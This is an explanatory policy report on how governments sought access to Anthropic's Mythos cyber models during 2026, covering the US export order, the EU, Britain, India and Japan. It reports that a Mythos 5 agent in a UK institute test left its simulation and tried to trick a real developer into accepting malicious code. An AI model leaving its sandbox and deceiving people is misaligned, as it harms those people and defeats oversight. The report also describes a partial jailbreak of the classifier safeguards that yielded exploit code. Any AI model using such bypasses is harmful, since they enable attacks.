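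Members of the European Parliament discussed Mythos in committee on 6 May and called on the Commission to act urgently, as Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models* reports. Anthropic did not attend because it received the invitation "at short notice", according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. A Dutch member called its absence "extremely worrying".

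It is less clear when the Commission formally asked for access. Schaefer (2026), in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*, reports Regnier as saying that the Commission had tried for weeks without success. But when a journalist asked him on 11 May whether the Commission had requested Mythos, he avoided the question, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. He said there had been "four to five meetings" and that it was too early to speculate about access. By 28 May, Commission officials were travelling to San Francisco to ask Anthropic to make the model available to the EU, according to people familiar with the plans cited in Bloomberg Government's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026).

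The EU wanted access to Mythos to test its own networks and those of European banks, infrastructure operators and technology companies, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in TechRadar's *EU to talk with Anthropic over access to Mythos AI Model*. This request went well beyond the evaluation access that UK AISI had.

### OpenAI's offer

In early May, George Osborne, a former British finance minister who headed OpenAI for Countries, wrote to the Commission to offer access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of OpenAI's latest model for vetted cyber defenders. He said that companies like OpenAI "shouldn't be the sole arbiters of cyber safety". OpenAI also planned to give access to European companies and national governments, and to hold security briefings with its engineers.

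On 11 May this was still an offer, although some reports described it as access the EU already had. Regnier said that the EU had not decided who would use the model and named three possible recipients: ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency; the AI Office; and DG Connect, the Commission's department for digital policy. OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* says that the company has since worked with EU and national agencies to equip them with its most advanced cyber models, but this is the company's own account.

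The offer embarrassed Anthropic, and Tech Brew wrote that OpenAI probably intended it partly as a competitive move. The offer also weakened the security case for keeping Mythos from the EU, because GPT-5.5 had done almost as well as Mythos on the British test. Refusing Mythos to European agencies no longer kept that level of ability from them.

### Whether Anthropic needed American permission

Anthropic told the Commission that it needed the US government's permission to share Mythos, according to a CNBC report summarised in Mint's *Anthropic grants EU access to Mythos*. Quartz (2026) also reports that Anthropic required Washington's clearance before giving any foreign government access. Citing Bloomberg, it adds that Washington had blocked at least some earlier attempts to expand the programme.

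Anthropic did not mention such a condition in its 2 June announcement, referring only to several weeks of "close collaboration" with the US government and others. No published American rule at the time clearly required a licence for a foreign agency to use a hosted model, so the requirement was probably political rather than legal. Anthropic still had good reason to treat a White House objection as binding, because it was trying to end a damaging quarrel with the administration.

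The Commission held talks with the US administration in the week before Anthropic's offer, so it evidently took the condition seriously. The negotiations were hard because Anthropic could blame Washington for the delay, and the administration could leave the company to deliver the refusal. Stéphanie Yon-Courtin, a French member of the European Parliament, told Schaefer that Europe could not claim strategic autonomy "if Washington decides which AI models we are allowed to see".

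### Why Britain came first

Britain offered Anthropic a specialised testing body, UK AISI, with three years of comparable results. The institute could confirm or correct the company's claims, and other governments gave its findings more weight than anything Anthropic published itself. Harry Law, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, told Schaefer that the institute had "a proven track record", while the EU AI Office was "an unknown quantity". He suggested that Anthropic wanted the best outside testers with the least risk of leaks and the least bureaucracy.

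The EU was less specific on each point. A month after the launch, it had not chosen among three possible recipients. When Politico asked what safeguards the EU was preparing in case one of them received such a model, Regnier promised the necessary precautions but described none.

The AI Act gave the EU a legal power that Britain lacked. From August 2026, the EU would be able to fine developers up to 3% of their global revenue or €15 million for refusing access to the riskiest models, according to Tech Brew. This gave Anthropic some reason to cooperate, but perhaps also to be careful about what it showed a future regulator. The power would have been of limited help in getting what the EU wanted most, because a right to evaluate a model does not oblige the developer to let ENISA or a bank use it for repairs.

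Diplomatic ties may also have helped Britain get access. TeckNexus' *Anthropic Mythos Model* presents UK AISI's access as a sign that Washington trusts Britain. But UK AISI had already tested Mythos before the White House's objections became public, and its working relationships with developers explain its early access at least as well.

### The offer to ENISA

Reports date Anthropic's offer to ENISA differently, mostly because it took several days to become public. Commission officials met the company in San Francisco on Thursday 28 May, although Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* puts the meeting on 29 May. A Politico report, reposted by BeauHD in *Anthropic Invites EU To Access Mythos* (2026), says the formal invitation followed the meeting. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) says Anthropic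 told the Commission of its decision over the weekend, which would be 30 or 31 May. The offer became public on Monday 1 June.

ENISA had an invitation to join Project Glasswing, but the EU did not yet have access, contrary to several headlines that week. "It's been offered but the conditions are still being agreed", ENISA's spokesperson said (Dubois and Murgia, 2026, *Anthropic offers EU access to Mythos*). The Commission welcomed only "potential future access".

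Two issues held up the agreement. The EU had to arrange secure access on its own side, which Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* describes as its priority. The parties also had to agree on how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems when European bodies used the model, according to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*. This mattered because ENISA would have had to send code from any system it scanned to an American company's service.

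On 2 June Anthropic announced that it was extending Glasswing to about 150 new organisations in more than 15 countries. Most of them provide critical infrastructure, and the group added industries such as power, water and healthcare. This brought the total to about 200, including the original 50 or so, according to CTV News' *Anthropic Mythos access to grow four-fold to about 200 Glasswing partners*. Each newcomer had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before using the model, so not all 200 were using it on that date. Anthropic did not name the newcomers, so it is unclear whether they included ENISA.

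This expansion was about twice as large as the one the White House had opposed five weeks earlier, and neither side fully explained the change. Anthropic credited its work with the government and the security industry. Improved relations between the company and the administration probably helped. OpenAI's release of a comparable model may also have helped, because it had made restricting Mythos less useful.

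ENISA did not get to use the offer before the US order of 12 June. Chatham House notes that the order also shut out cyber defenders in partner countries. On 1 July the Commission confirmed that the invitation had "not yet concretely materialized in effective access", according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026).

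## The US order of 12 June 2026 and its partial reversal

Anthropic was still negotiating with ENISA when it released a newer generation of Mythos on 9 June 2026. It launched Claude Fable 5 for the general public and Claude Mythos 5 for a small number of Project Glasswing partners. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to keep both models from foreign nationals, and within hours the company switched them off for everyone.

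### One model with different safeguards

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), as do the 5.1 versions that followed them. Mythos 5 differs from Fable 5 only in having fewer safeguards, although the German Marshall Fund calls Fable the smaller of the two. A member of the public who got past all of Fable's safeguards would therefore have something close to Mythos 5.

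Fable's most important safeguards are classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange for signs of a harmful cyber task and block the answer if they find any. Anthropic set them to also block ambiguous requests and a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless. Someone who finds a minor way around the classifiers may therefore get an answer to a request in this margin without learning anything dangerous. A universal jailbreak would be much worse because it would unlock a wide range of harmful abilities at once. Anthropic also required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could detect and study misuse.

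Before the launch, Anthropic's staff, the US government, UK AISI and private testers spent thousands of hours attacking these safeguards. None of them found a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had also approved the release, as Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports.

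### The letter and the shutdown

Researchers at Amazon then found a way past some of Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so it had little to gain from exaggerating the problem. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took part in the company's contacts with the US government, according to a person cited in The Spokesman-Review's *Anthropic shuts down Mythos access after sweeping U.S. order*.

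On Friday 12 June Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, told Anthropic by letter that it would now need an individual licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, inside or outside the United States. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) adds that he threatened criminal and civil penalties. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the export regulations also treat organisations incorporated abroad as foreign, but not permanent residents of the United States. Some reports wrongly listed green-card holders among those barred.

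The government could have approved particular foreign users, because the order required a licence rather than imposing a ban. But Anthropic had only about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), and no reliable way to check nationality in real time. An internet address shows roughly where a user is, but it can't distinguish a Canadian engineer in Seattle from an American one. Anthropic therefore switched off both models for all users.

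Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, suggests that the shutdown may also have served a political purpose. This is possible, because it made American customers feel the effects of an order aimed at foreigners. But the risk of prosecution for letting in the wrong user was sufficient reason for the company to shut down access.

The European Commission said over the weekend that the episode showed why Europe needs technological sovereignty. On Sunday 14 June more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, asked the US government to lift the restrictions. Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, on Monday. On Thursday two House Democrats and two House Republicans sent Lutnick twelve questions about his evidence and legal authority.

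One website reported that Fable had returned around 18 or 19 June. It later withdrew the claim, and both models were still off on 22 June, according to Tech Jacks Solutions.

### The administration's reasons and Anthropic's reply

Lutnick wrote in the letter that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, but he gave no evidence for this. David Sacks, who had been President Trump's AI adviser, offered a fuller defence on X. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), Sacks said that a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated the jailbreak and that Anthropic had refused the administration's request to fix Fable or withdraw it. He presented the export control as a last resort and hoped that Fable would soon be back on sale.

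Anthropic replied that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness. It claimed that the vulnerabilities in question were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. The company argued that if governments recalled models for such weaknesses, no developer could release a new model.

Anthropic's later account was a little less dismissive, because it acknowledged the code that showed how to exploit a flaw. But by then Anthropic had tested eight other models, and all of them could write the same demonstration. They included older, weaker Claude models, two OpenAI models and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model. If these results are right, a Chinese intelligence officer could have got the same help from Kimi.

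Anthropic had a lot of money at stake, so its tests need independent confirmation. The government's testing has been no easier to examine. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, S&P Global (2026) reported. He pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body. Yet Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested the original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. CAISI could have believed this and still worried about one weakness, but Kessler's account is hard to accept without seeing the evaluation.

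The risk of more serious flaws was a better argument for the administration than the flaws Amazon's researchers found. One way past the classifiers suggests there may be others, and a serious one would give Mythos 5's abilities to anyone with a Fable account. Anthropic itself expected that somebody would eventually find a universal jailbreak.

That argument does not explain the order's scope. An American criminal could have exploited the same weakness, but the order did not apply to Americans. It also does not explain why Lutnick included Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to bypass and was available only to vetted organisations. Fear of diversion explains that part better, since outsiders had already gained access to Mythos Preview in April despite Anthropic's controls.

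Some observers suspected that the order was motivated by a grudge against Anthropic. The Pentagon had blacklisted the company after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with similar cyber abilities. But two weeks later the government asked OpenAI to limit a new model, which suggests that the security concern was real. However, this was only a request, without the threat of prosecution that came with the order to Anthropic.

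### What export law allows

BIS has long used "is informed" letters to tell a single company privately that it now needs a licence for certain exports. The letters take effect at once, without public consultation. BIS has used them fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The June letter was new in covering every foreigner in the world.

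Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two powers Lutnick relied on. One is a regulation that lets BIS send such letters when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks public reports of the models' offensive abilities give some support to a finding of that risk, but knows of no precedent for using the regulation to require a licence for every country.

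The other power comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used this power. The four House members asked whether the department had consulted other agencies and given public notice, as the Act requires before it identifies such a technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026)). Kessler later testified that "is informed" letters do not necessarily need the same review by other departments as licence applications. This may be true of ordinary letters, but it does not answer the House members' question about emerging technologies.

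Each power supports only part of the order. The military intelligence regulation clearly permits a private letter but applies to particular countries. The power over emerging technologies could apply more widely but appears to require a public process.

Lutnick also needed to show that foreigners received an export when they used the models, even though the model weights did not move. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS told companies that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Those opinions were still on its website in June 2026. In January the House had passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote use. The bill suggests that BIS did not already have this power, but it is weaker evidence than the opinions because legislators sometimes pass a law just to remove doubt.

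The deemed-export rule does not help the government much either. It requires a release of technology or source code, and BIS explained in 2016 that potential access alone is not a release. The rule also excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled engineer can work backwards from it to something like the source. Harvard Law Review uses this exclusion to answer an argument the Commerce Department might make about distillation, in which a rival trains a model on another model's answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of distillation. But distillation takes a massive number of queries, so it would justify a limit on heavy use more easily than a ban that covers even a single query.

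Rozenshtein considers three things that the government might have been trying to control. The most natural target is the model weights, which the unenforced 2025 control also covered. But an order limited to weights would affect only the foreigners at Anthropic who handle them, some of whom might be needed to fix the problem. The government could instead treat dangerous answers as exports, because controlled "technology" includes information needed to develop or use other controlled items, and attack code might qualify. But Lutnick's letter named the models rather than any kind of answer. Finally, the government could try to control all access on the grounds that Anthropic's safeguards were unreliable, but the dispute between the two sides was about whether they were.

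Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce Department adviser, thought the letter was so badly drafted that it might not have restricted chatbot access at all, according to Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models*. If he was right, Anthropic switched off a service that the order had not lawfully forbidden, though it could hardly have kept the models running while it waited for a court to rule.

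The constitutional objections concern free speech and fair procedure. Export regulations exempt software that is already widely available, and the Harvard Law Review connects that exemption to the First Amendment's protection of free access to information. It suggests that Anthropic might have been able to use the exemption. This seems doubtful because nobody outside the company could download Fable, even though millions of people could use it.

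Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June. It argued that the order exceeded the department's powers and that Fable was "informational material", which a sanctions law protects from government restrictions. That protection is in a different statute from the Export Control Reform Act, so Legion would have had to show why it applied. A federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects computer source code. That helps a challenger somewhat, though an answer a machine writes on request differs from code a programmer publishes. A simpler, procedural objection is that the government took a product off the market by private letter, without a hearing or any published standard that its developer had failed to meet. The government lifted the order a week after Legion sued, which left the court little to undo.

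Washington may have had a better legal option. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish a temporary control defining the technical features of the models that concern it. Every developer would then know whether its next model was covered, and foreign governments could at least read the rule.

### Who kept access

| User | After 12 June | After 26 June | On 1 July |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General public in any country (Fable 5) | None | None | Restored |
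| US organisations on the government's list (Mythos 5) | None | Permitted, including for foreign employees | Restored |
| Other Glasswing partners, American and foreign (Mythos 5) | None | None | Anthropic still discussing expansion with the government |
| Existing users of Mythos Preview | Not covered by the order | No change | No change |
| ENISA | Invited but not connected | No change | Still not connected |

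Lutnick's letter named only the two new models, and Anthropic announced that access to its others would continue. American companies that had used Mythos Preview since April could therefore apparently keep scanning their code with it. Chatham House describes the EU as having lost its access to Mythos days after Anthropic offered it, but ENISA had no account, so the EU lost only the prospect of access. The order's terms did not forbid Anthropic from giving ENISA the older model, but the company was trying to settle a dispute with Washington about foreign users, so it had a strong reason not to add a new one.

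Chatham House also mentions reports that Anthropic engineers were helping the National Security Agency use Mythos in cyber operations against adversaries. This would give Washington a military reason to keep the model from rivals.

### The "trusted partners" idea at the G7

Leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democracies, met at Evian in France while both models were off. Chatham House reports attempts at the summit to renegotiate a scheme that would give certain countries, called "trusted partners", access to the most advanced AI. Under such a scheme, an American ally could have relied on a promise from the US government instead of an invitation from a company.

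The governments do not appear to have agreed on anything. RUSI reports that European leaders met Trump and the heads of AI companies but did not discuss the June order or reach any conclusive result. At a working lunch, the chief executives of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI called for an American-led coalition with binding safety rules, organised access to advanced models and chip controls that exclude adversaries, according to the German Marshall Fund. The companies' proposal could not bind Washington to supply anyone.

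After meeting business leaders at the summit, Trump also said that Anthropic was no longer a threat to national security. That statement may have mattered more to Anthropic than the proposals.

### The list of 26 June

Two weeks after the order, Lutnick sent Anthropic a second letter. It removed the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for the organisations listed in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Albergotti and Smith reported that the annex listed more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies. In a Reuters report published by The Indian Express, a source said many of them belonged to Project Glasswing.

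Anthropic had chosen the users since April, but with this list the Commerce Secretary took over that decision. He could change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

The list also made access depend on a person's employer rather than their nationality. A French engineer at an approved American bank could use Mythos 5, while an American engineer at a French bank could not. This made sense for security, since an employer can supervise its staff and answer for them, but it left allied governments with no way to qualify.

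The list also determined which American organisations could use Mythos 5, because Anthropic restored the model only to the approved group. An export control does not normally restrict an American company with no foreign staff. John Coleman of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free speech organisation, complained that nobody knew how the government had picked the companies or why it had excluded the rest.

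OpenAI announced on the same day that it was delaying the full release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and would first give the model to a small group of trusted partners whose participation it had shared with the government. Some accounts describe these customers as government-approved, but OpenAI's wording could mean only that it told officials whom it had chosen. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, seemed to confirm that the government had a say in the choice when he objected to "the government picking the customers", though he supported extensive safety testing. OpenAI called the arrangement a short-term step.

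OpenAI's customers did not lose access, because nobody outside the company and its testers was using GPT-5.6 yet. A request before release is less disruptive than an order afterwards, but it is harder for a foreign government to notice or contest.

### How and when the models returned

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the export controls on both models, 18 days after imposing them. Fable 5 became available worldwide the next day. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) dates Fable 5's return to 30 June, the day the controls were withdrawn.

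Reports give three dates for the return of Mythos 5 because it came back in stages. On 26 June the government allowed the listed organisations to use it, and Anthropic began reconnecting them. The German Marshall Fund dates the restored access to 30 June, the day the licence requirement ended and Anthropic confirmed that a set of US organisations had the model again. On 1 July Anthropic added a notice that both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were back. Not every earlier user had Mythos 5 again, however, because the company was still coordinating with the government on returning it to other American and foreign Glasswing partners. Washington thus kept influence over foreign access even though it no longer formally required a licence.

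According to Spencer Fane, Anthropic agreed in return to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to restore the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke these commitments. He set no criteria for doing so and provided for no notice or appeal.

The company also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks harmless requests from ordinary programmers more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models, staff to help with testing and a large amount of computing power for joint research.

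To avoid another argument about how serious a weakness is, Anthropic proposed a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. A jailbreak would score higher if it gave users more ability than existing tools, worked for many kinds of attack, took little effort to turn into a real attack and was easy to find. The June weakness would score low on the first criterion if Anthropic's comparison with other models is right. Anthropic helped design the scale and has an interest in that result, so governments would need to be able to score cases themselves.

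### Was the order justified?

Hosted access makes it fairly easy to stop a service first and investigate afterwards. If the Amazon report had revealed a universal jailbreak, each day of delay could have given attackers a tool that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general sale. The order lasted less than three weeks and ended with stronger safeguards. Théodore Christakis, a law professor, accepts that it may have reflected a legitimate cybersecurity concern, and argues in *The Anthropic episode* that nobody should read it as a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe. The evidence supports him on Europe, since the order required nothing of any European government and the shutdown also affected Americans, although Washington let American organisations back in first when it relaxed the order.

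Reddie mainly criticises officials for using rules designed for goods and information that cross borders to control the use of a service that stays in one place. He also warns that such controls make companies responsible for judging their users' intentions. The first point is convincing and helps explain why the remedy did not fit the problem. The government was worried about faulty safeguards, but the law it could use most quickly was written to restrict foreigners. A power to suspend an unsafe model for everyone would have fitted better. Days before the order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a power to block dangerous models, with outside assessment and protection against political favouritism.

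RUSI worries that governments are now deciding access to AI as a matter of national security, by criteria that outsiders cannot see. It adds that a company negotiating alone is easy to pressure, particularly if the government has already labelled it a supply chain risk. Anthropic's June commitments are consistent with this account but do not prove coercion, because the company had worked with the government on testing for almost two years and had its own reasons to want more cooperation. Kessler's testimony is better evidence for RUSI's concern. He told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the supposedly voluntary process in Trump's June executive order, which expressly ruled out mandatory licensing.

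Chatham House argues that the government's policy changes confused markets and that shutting out allied defenders and safety institutes made everyone less prepared for a shared crisis. The 18-day interruption plausibly harmed defenders, but probably only modestly, since they still had other models. The loss of outside testing may have been more important. UK AISI had helped to test Fable's safeguards before launch, but in its account of the repair Anthropic names only an American agency as having tested the new ones. Allies were therefore being asked to rely on assurances from Anthropic and the US government, which had just cut off their access, that the fix worked.

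A short emergency suspension of Fable 5 was defensible given what officials may have feared on 12 June. The case for barring every foreigner from both models is much weaker, and weakened further as Anthropic's test results came in. The administration could have limited the damage by exempting UK AISI and vetted allied defenders from the start, or by adding them to the 26 June list.

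## Britain, the EU, India and Japan seek access, July to December 2026

After the US government withdrew its export controls on 30 June, anyone abroad could use Fable 5 again, but foreign governments still had to wait for Mythos 5. In late July, only a US-approved group could use Mythos 5, according to FedScoop's *FBI sees Anthropic's Mythos as a law enforcement challenge*.

Over the following months, Britain, the EU and India each received some version of Mythos, at different times and for different purposes. The table shows the position in early December.

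| Recipient government | Model | Purpose | Granted or refused | Present status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Britain (UK AISI) | Mythos 5 | Evaluation | In use by 25 July | Follow-up research published in October |
| Britain (UK AISI) | Mythos 5.1 | Evaluation | Withheld at launch, 1 September | Supply never confirmed |
| Britain (UK AISI) | Model underlying Mythos 5.2 | Evaluation | Before release on 9 November | Tested |
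| Britain (UK AISI) | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra | Evaluation | Before release | Tested |
| EU (ENISA) | Mythos 5 | Testing | Confirmed 10 September | No withdrawal reported |
| EU (ENISA) | Mythos 5.1 | Testing | Not included, 10 September | No later grant confirmed |
| India (CERT-In) | Mythos, version not stated | Finding software flaws | Reported 4 November | Small experiments |
| Japan | Mythos Preview | Bank security | Three banks, reported in May | No confirmed access for a government agency |
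| Australia | Mythos 5 | Cyber defence | Barred by the June order | No confirmed access |

### Britain loses early access and regains it

UK AISI had attacked Fable 5's safeguards before the June launch, so it already knew the model underneath Mythos 5. It had Mythos 5 itself by 25 July. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the institute ran seven models on simulated company networks from 25 to 28 July, with the developer's classifiers switched off for Mythos 5. The institute also tested Claude Opus 5, a general-purpose model that Anthropic released in late July, according to Anthropic's assessment of the model. In April the institute had Mythos Preview, although ITPro dates British access to Mythos 5 to that month.

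During the July tests, a Mythos 5 agent left the simulation and tried to trick a real software developer into accepting malicious code, which the developer refused. The institute stopped the tests within about an hour of a security alert. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, later recreated the episode in simulations to find out why the model had done this.

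On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners but not to the institute. It gave the institute no explanation, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had made clear no organisation outside the United States had the model, according to The Indian Express. He pointed out that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release and could still examine models that represent "industry-wide capability jumps", according to Mint. Such testing can help a government learn what AI in general can do, but it is less useful for checking one developer's claims about its own model.

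Later in September, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models until US officials had tested them. Stan adds that a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. An American official told Politico that the request applied because the companies were American and "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". The official may have meant that American testers always go first, which would allow British tests before a public release. A stricter policy must have had exceptions, because the institute had tested both Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra that summer.

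eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* asks why Mythos 5.1 was different, given that Anthropic had restricted Mythos 5 to selected US organisations too and still let the institute test it. The July incident may be part of the answer. Anthropic paused some external cyber evaluations afterwards and tightened its monitoring. But ITPro, citing the Financial Times, reports that similar American organisations did receive Mythos 5.1, so caution about outside testing cannot explain the whole decision. British officials told the Financial Times that they feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies. The White House request suggests that they should have worried more about the US government. Anthropic had announced at the launch that it was coordinating with the government to bring in more domestic and international partners as quickly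 as possible.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had dropped the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, announced this the next day. The Telegraph attributed the reversal to his lobbying, while Narayan credited a recent summit with King Charles III where ministers talked to technology executives. Neither explanation includes anything Britain gave in return.

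The reversal removed an American objection but did not require any company to supply a model. The institute still relies on voluntary agreements, so a developer could leave it out again for its own reasons.

Narayan named only one model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and nobody has confirmed that Britain ever received Mythos 5.1. This mattered less after Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that UK AISI, the American research organisation METR and a third outside tester had tested the underlying model before the release. The public model, Fable 5.2, has the same underlying model, so the article does not establish how many safeguards were active when UK AISI tested it.

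By early December the institute had also tested GPT-6.2 Astra with OpenAI's cyber safeguards removed. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the model broke into the institute's hardest simulated network in all 12 attempts, and that a typical run took about 15 hours and cost $168. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by advising organisations to take old systems offline and to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as outdated. Evaluation access can therefore benefit a whole country even if its government never runs the model on its own networks. Britain is also running frontier AI on some government networks. In an October speech reported by NDTV Profit, Narayan said that two government trials of frontier AI had found over 1,000 possible flaws.

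### ENISA receives Mythos 5 but not its successor

At the end of May, Anthropic had invited ENISA to use Mythos. Months of argument over the type and scope of access followed, which the June order complicated further, according to a Bloomberg report, *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (Business Standard, 2026). On 10 September, European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed that ENISA had Mythos 5 and was "testing it now". Euronews covered the news under the headline *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026).

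ENISA did not get Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had released nine days earlier. In April, UK AISI had been testing Mythos while the EU had no access to it, but in mid-September Britain and the EU were in the same position for a while, with access to Mythos 5 but not 5.1.

Some European organisations may have benefited from Mythos 5 before ENISA did. On 21 August Anthropic began using the model in Claude Security, which scans a customer's code and lists flaws with suggested repairs. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that most of the danger comes from users who can steer a model directly. A customer who receives only a proposed repair cannot ask the model to build an attack. Any customer with a Claude Enterprise plan could use the service, and the announcement mentions no restriction by country.

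This may be nearly as useful as direct access for a government that wants to repair its own software, but it would not suit an agency that wants to study what the model can do. It also does not solve the problem that held up ENISA's talks in June, because the customer still has to give its code to an American company.

### India keeps its tests small, and Japan's banks go first

The Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In), the national agency that deals with cyber attacks, has accepted access to Mythos but limits the data it sends to the model. A senior official told The Indian Express in early November that the agency had recently received Mythos and was running small, controlled experiments in finding software flaws. CERT-In is wary of exposing large amounts of government and infrastructure data to a model that runs on external servers and over which it has little direct control.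 The official did not say which version of Mythos the agency has.

The agency has good reasons for caution. It had recently revealed that AI agents had broken into Indian firms and reached sensitive data, and The Indian Express reported that the agents belonged to Anthropic and OpenAI. The US National Security Agency has also reportedly used Mythos offensively. India is not a likely target, but a list of weaknesses in its power grid would be valuable to any intelligence agency.

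Because of this caution, CERT-In learns least about the systems it most needs to protect. It could reduce this gap by starting with open-source software that Indian agencies use, since anyone can already read that code.

Indian officials and companies had wanted access for months. In April the finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, told banks to prepare for attacks that used Mythos, although Anthropic's programme then had no Indian members. According to The Tech Portal, Nasscom, the Indian technology industry's association, wrote to Anthropic that Indian companies should be included because they maintain code used all over the world. Anthropic let some Indian organisations join in June but did not name them.

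By November a private Indian company had apparently got ahead of the government in gaining access. Data Ingenious, which makes an email platform in Jaipur, said on 21 November, 12 days after the release of Mythos 5.2, that it had access to the model. The claim is the company's own, and it has not disclosed what it has done with the model.

Semafor's *Japan, EU seek out AI models for cyber defense* reported in May that three Japanese banks had received access to Mythos after the US Treasury secretary met Japan's prime minister. The timing suggests the meeting helped, though Semafor does not claim to know what the two discussed. The banks' access does not necessarily help a Japanese ministry or a power station operator, because each has its own software to check. A wider Japanese programme would need further approvals, and there is no public sign that a government agency has received one.

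### Should the Five Eyes come first?

Australia belongs to the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing group with Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, but the June order barred its security agencies from Mythos 5 along with everyone else abroad. HeadTopics' *US Lawmaker Lori Trahan Urges Priority AI Access for Australia* reports that in November Trahan, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, called this a mistake and argued that Australia and the other Five Eyes partners should have priority. She said the United States relies on these relationships and proposed a shared "Western stack" of software tools.

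The case for sharing with the Five Eyes rests mainly on trust. Their agencies already handle each other's secrets and have procedures for vetting staff, so Washington would take less risk sharing a dangerous model with them than with a government it knows less well. David Wroe of Good Ancestors, an Australian organisation, welcomed Trahan's comments. He also thought it understandable that American companies and officials are careful about who gets tools this powerful.

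But membership has been a poor guide to who got access. Britain is the closest American intelligence partner and still went without Mythos 5.1 in September. A rule based on intelligence ties would also put New Zealand ahead of India and Japan, although far more of the world's software and banking depends on India and Japan. Nasscom's argument supports giving access first to whoever maintains the software that most people use. That would do more for defence, but Washington would have to trust organisations it cannot supervise as closely.

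Wroe also wants the United States to build AI infrastructure in trusted countries, and Anthropic is considering Australia as a second location to train its models. A training centre would give Australia some influence over Anthropic, because the company would need Australian land and electricity. It would not by itself entitle Australian agencies to use the models trained there.

### The trusted partner list and the verification programme

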